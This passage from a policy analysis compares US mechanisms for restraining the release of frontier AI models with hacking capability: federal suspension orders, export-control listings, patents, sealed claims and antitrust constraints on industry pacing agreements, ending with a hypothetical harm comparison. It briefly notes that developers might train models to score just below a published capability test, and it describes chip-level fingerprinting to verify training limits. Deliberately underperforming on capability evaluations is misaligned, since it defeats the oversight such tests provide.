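| Who decides | Commerce secretary | The government; exact powers unsettled | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A model the government considers unsafe | Imminent risk from one of three causes |
| If a rival releases | No express exception | No published provision | No published provision |
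| Challenge | Hearing first; court after a final order | Federal court | The judge rules before any suspension |
| End | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No published limit | No published limit |

President Trump could block any of these proposals. In September he suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI, saying that existing powers were enough. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats voting together would still need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

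### High thresholds, capture and free speech

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California's SB 53, whose definition Counsel Stack reproduces. In California, they help determine which risks a company must plan for and report. Using them to decide when the government may intervene is much more restrictive. Suppose criminals use a model to carry out 400 separate attacks that cost $5 million each. The total damage is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A hacking capability is quite likely to do harm through many smaller attacks like these.

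A lower threshold would give officials more room to interfere with ordinary products, so an alternative is to add milder powers that apply earlier. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. The duty of care proposed in the Senate might allow this, though nobody has settled what counts as "reasonable".

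Critics also worry about capture, in which companies shape the laws meant to restrain them. Anthropic wrote its draft for an industry it helps lead. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. They also objected to replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models.

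The bills try to spare small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed outside assessor. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The developer would choose its own assessor, however, and the assessor might be lenient to avoid losing such a large customer. The government could revoke a careless assessor's licence, which gives assessors a reason to be strict. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on an online forum, points out that employees could report dangers confidentially to the government but could lose their jobs for it, because the bill leaves out the whistleblower protections from an earlier draft.

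Free speech is a harder problem, because an order stopping a developer from publishing weights could be a prior restraint. American courts have treated source code as speech, but haven't settled whether weights are speech too. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove its case. Anthropic's draft fits that rule better than the FRONTIER Act, which could keep a developer out of court for up to 45 days. The government would probably argue, as it did about Bernstein's encryption program, that it was restricting what the model does. That argument is more convincing for a hosted service than for published weights.

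### Export controls with published criteria

The government could replace private letters to single companies with an entry on the Commerce Control List, the public list of items that need an export licence. The entry might cover any unpublished model that passes a stated test of hacking ability. Developers would know in advance whether they needed a licence, though some might train their models to score just below the passing score.

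The Commerce Department would decide with other agencies. The 2018 export law requires them to consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology and whether controls would limit its spread. A rival's release would therefore be a reason to drop the entry, but wouldn't end it automatically. A company refused a licence can appeal within the department, though the law limits what it can argue in court. Entries normally stay until officials remove them, but the department can also make temporary entries, which lapse after a year unless it extends them. It made one in January 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images.

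The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the department control foreigners' use of listed items over the internet. Its sponsors worried mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced American chips in data centres elsewhere, which the department addressed in an interim rule on 16 November. But if a model were itself a listed item, the Act could give the department the power over hosted access that the June order on Anthropic seemed to lack. Lau and colleagues report that in November lawmakers were also considering using the annual defence bill to ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips.

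None of these rules would stop a foreign developer from releasing its own model. Restricting that developer's access to chips could delay the model and lengthen the American developer's lead, but the restrictions have to start months or years before anyone knows what the model can do.

### Patents, pools and sealed claims

Hardly anyone has written about using patents to control frontier models, so the ideas come mostly from other fields. A company could patent a training method that gives models hacking skill and license it only for defence. The Broad Institute similarly uses its patent licences to restrict some uses of CRISPR. The company would decide the terms, and a competitor could challenge the patent before the Patent Office or in court. The restriction would last until the patent expired and would bind even a rival that invented the method independently.

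Controlling AI methods through patents would be difficult. An American patent commonly takes about two years to obtain and doesn't cover training done in China. The owner may be unable to tell what method a rival used. American courts reject patents on abstract ideas, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) an appeals court held that merely applying established machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable.

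Compulsory licensing could help spread safety methods. Under the Clean Air Act, the attorney general can ask a court to order a licence on reasonable terms when a company needs a patented technology to meet certain pollution standards, has no reasonable alternative, and the patent holder's refusal to license it threatens competition. A similar rule for AI could give every developer access to a better way of detecting misuse, but it would need mandatory safety standards first. It also wouldn't reveal methods that companies keep as trade secrets.

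In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, as American aircraft makers did in 1917. AI companies could require everyone who uses their pool to adopt certain safeguards. But a developer that didn't need the patents could ignore the pool, and leading companies might use their pool's terms to exclude a cheaper competitor.

Sealed, dated claims would protect credit without restricting anyone. In October 1939, months after publishing its neutron count, Joliot's group deposited a sealed note on chain reactions with the French Academy of Sciences, which opened it after the war. Anthropic's hashes of unrepaired software flaws serve a similar purpose today. Researchers decide when to open their claims, and would have good reason to do so as soon as a rival published the same result. Sealed claims might have helped in 1939, when physicists were competing for credit, but they wouldn't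 make up for the sales a company loses by withholding a capability.

### Agreements between competitors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. He proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development should slow. Trump responded that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" addressed the same subject. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits for developers and published training data.

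These proposals lack the terms an agreement would need. The companies would have to define the capability or amount of training that triggers a limit, choose who settles disputes, and decide what happens if an outsider releases an equivalent model. Without an exit clause for that case, members would keep losing customers after the limit had stopped protecting anyone. If the clause were too easy to use, a single careless competitor could end the agreement.

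Limits on training would be harder to check than limits on release. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. Inspectors would also need to know where large numbers of advanced chips were, since a hidden data centre would leave no records to compare.

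A large training run is difficult to hide. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 need most of a year. But a company could stay within a limit of 10²⁶ operations and still make an existing model much better at hacking, because extra training in one skill takes far less computing. Published training data would help outsiders detect this only if they could confirm that the data was complete.

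American antitrust law is another obstacle. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and customers or rivals can sue for three times their losses. A promise by the leading companies to keep their best products off the market looks a lot like an agreement to restrict supply, even if they make it for good reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society had banned competitive bidding, claiming that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

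Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this conflict, mainly under European law, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They thought companies could reduce the legal risk by designing their cooperation carefully. For instance, companies that agree on how to test a model can still each decide when to sell it. Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is also fairly safe legally, because one company can make the commitment alone and it doesn't limit anyone's output.

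Existing exemptions help companies share information more than they help them withhold products. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about vulnerabilities and incidents, but it does not permit competitors to exchange plans for future competition, which would probably include release dates. A June draft of the bills that Obernolte and Trahan later introduced would have renewed the act, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

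Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an agreement under antitrust law, though its answer wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act provides a stronger defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The safest course would be a new law that either exempted a narrowly defined pause or imposed the same limit on everyone, so that companies needed no agreement.

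### A hacking model with a rival four months behind

A hypothetical case, with invented numbers, shows how these mechanisms would compare. An American company has a model that can find and exploit flaws in common software. A foreign rival will publish the weights of an equivalent model in four months. Defenders need six months to make repairs, starting when they first get either model. Attackers do 10 units of harm for each month that they have either model and repairs are unfinished.

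In the export row, we assume that the company admits only vetted American organisations and that foreign organisations must do half of the repairs. In the other rows, it admits vetted defenders from every country unless an order stops it.

| Rule | When defenders start | When attackers get a model | When repairs end | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; immediate public release | At once | At once | Month 6 | 60 |
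| Report to a coordinator, who takes two weeks to bring in defenders | Month 0.5 | Month 4 | Month 6.5 | 25 |
| Federal order suspending all use | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 10 | 60 |
| Federal order with an exception for defenders | At once | Month 4 | Month 6 | 20 |
| Export licence | Half at once, half in month 4 | Month 4 | Months 6 and 10 | 40 |
| Patent licence for defence only | At once | Month 4 | Month 6 | 20 |
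| Agreement among American companies | At once | Month 4 | Month 6 | 20 |
| Agreement that the foreign rival joins, waiting two more months | At once | Month 6 | Month 6 | 0 |

The patent does not reduce the harm here, because the Patent Office would not grant it in time. The harm falls to 20 because the company chose to give access only to defenders, which it could have done without a patent. The agreement among American companies also achieves no more than the company could alone, unless another of them has the capability and would have released it sooner.

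The effect of the two federal orders would depend on their scope and length. The FRONTIER Act allows the secretary to restrict particular users or uses, so he could make an exception for defenders. If he suspended the model completely, nobody could use it for repairs until the rival published. A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, about two weeks longer than the American company's lead. Unless the secretary lifted the order, the company would be unable to sell its model during those two weeks, even though anyone could download an equivalent.

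He might not have the power to issue either order. If the attacks were numerous but small, they might never reach $1 billion in a single incident, and Anthropic's draft has a similarly high threshold. He would have even less power over the rival if its model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A voluntary report or the company's own access programme could begin without proof of an imminent catastrophe, so those measures are more likely to give defenders an early start.

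Only the last agreement delays the rival. A law in the rival's country could do the same, though China's draft export controls would allow most open releases.
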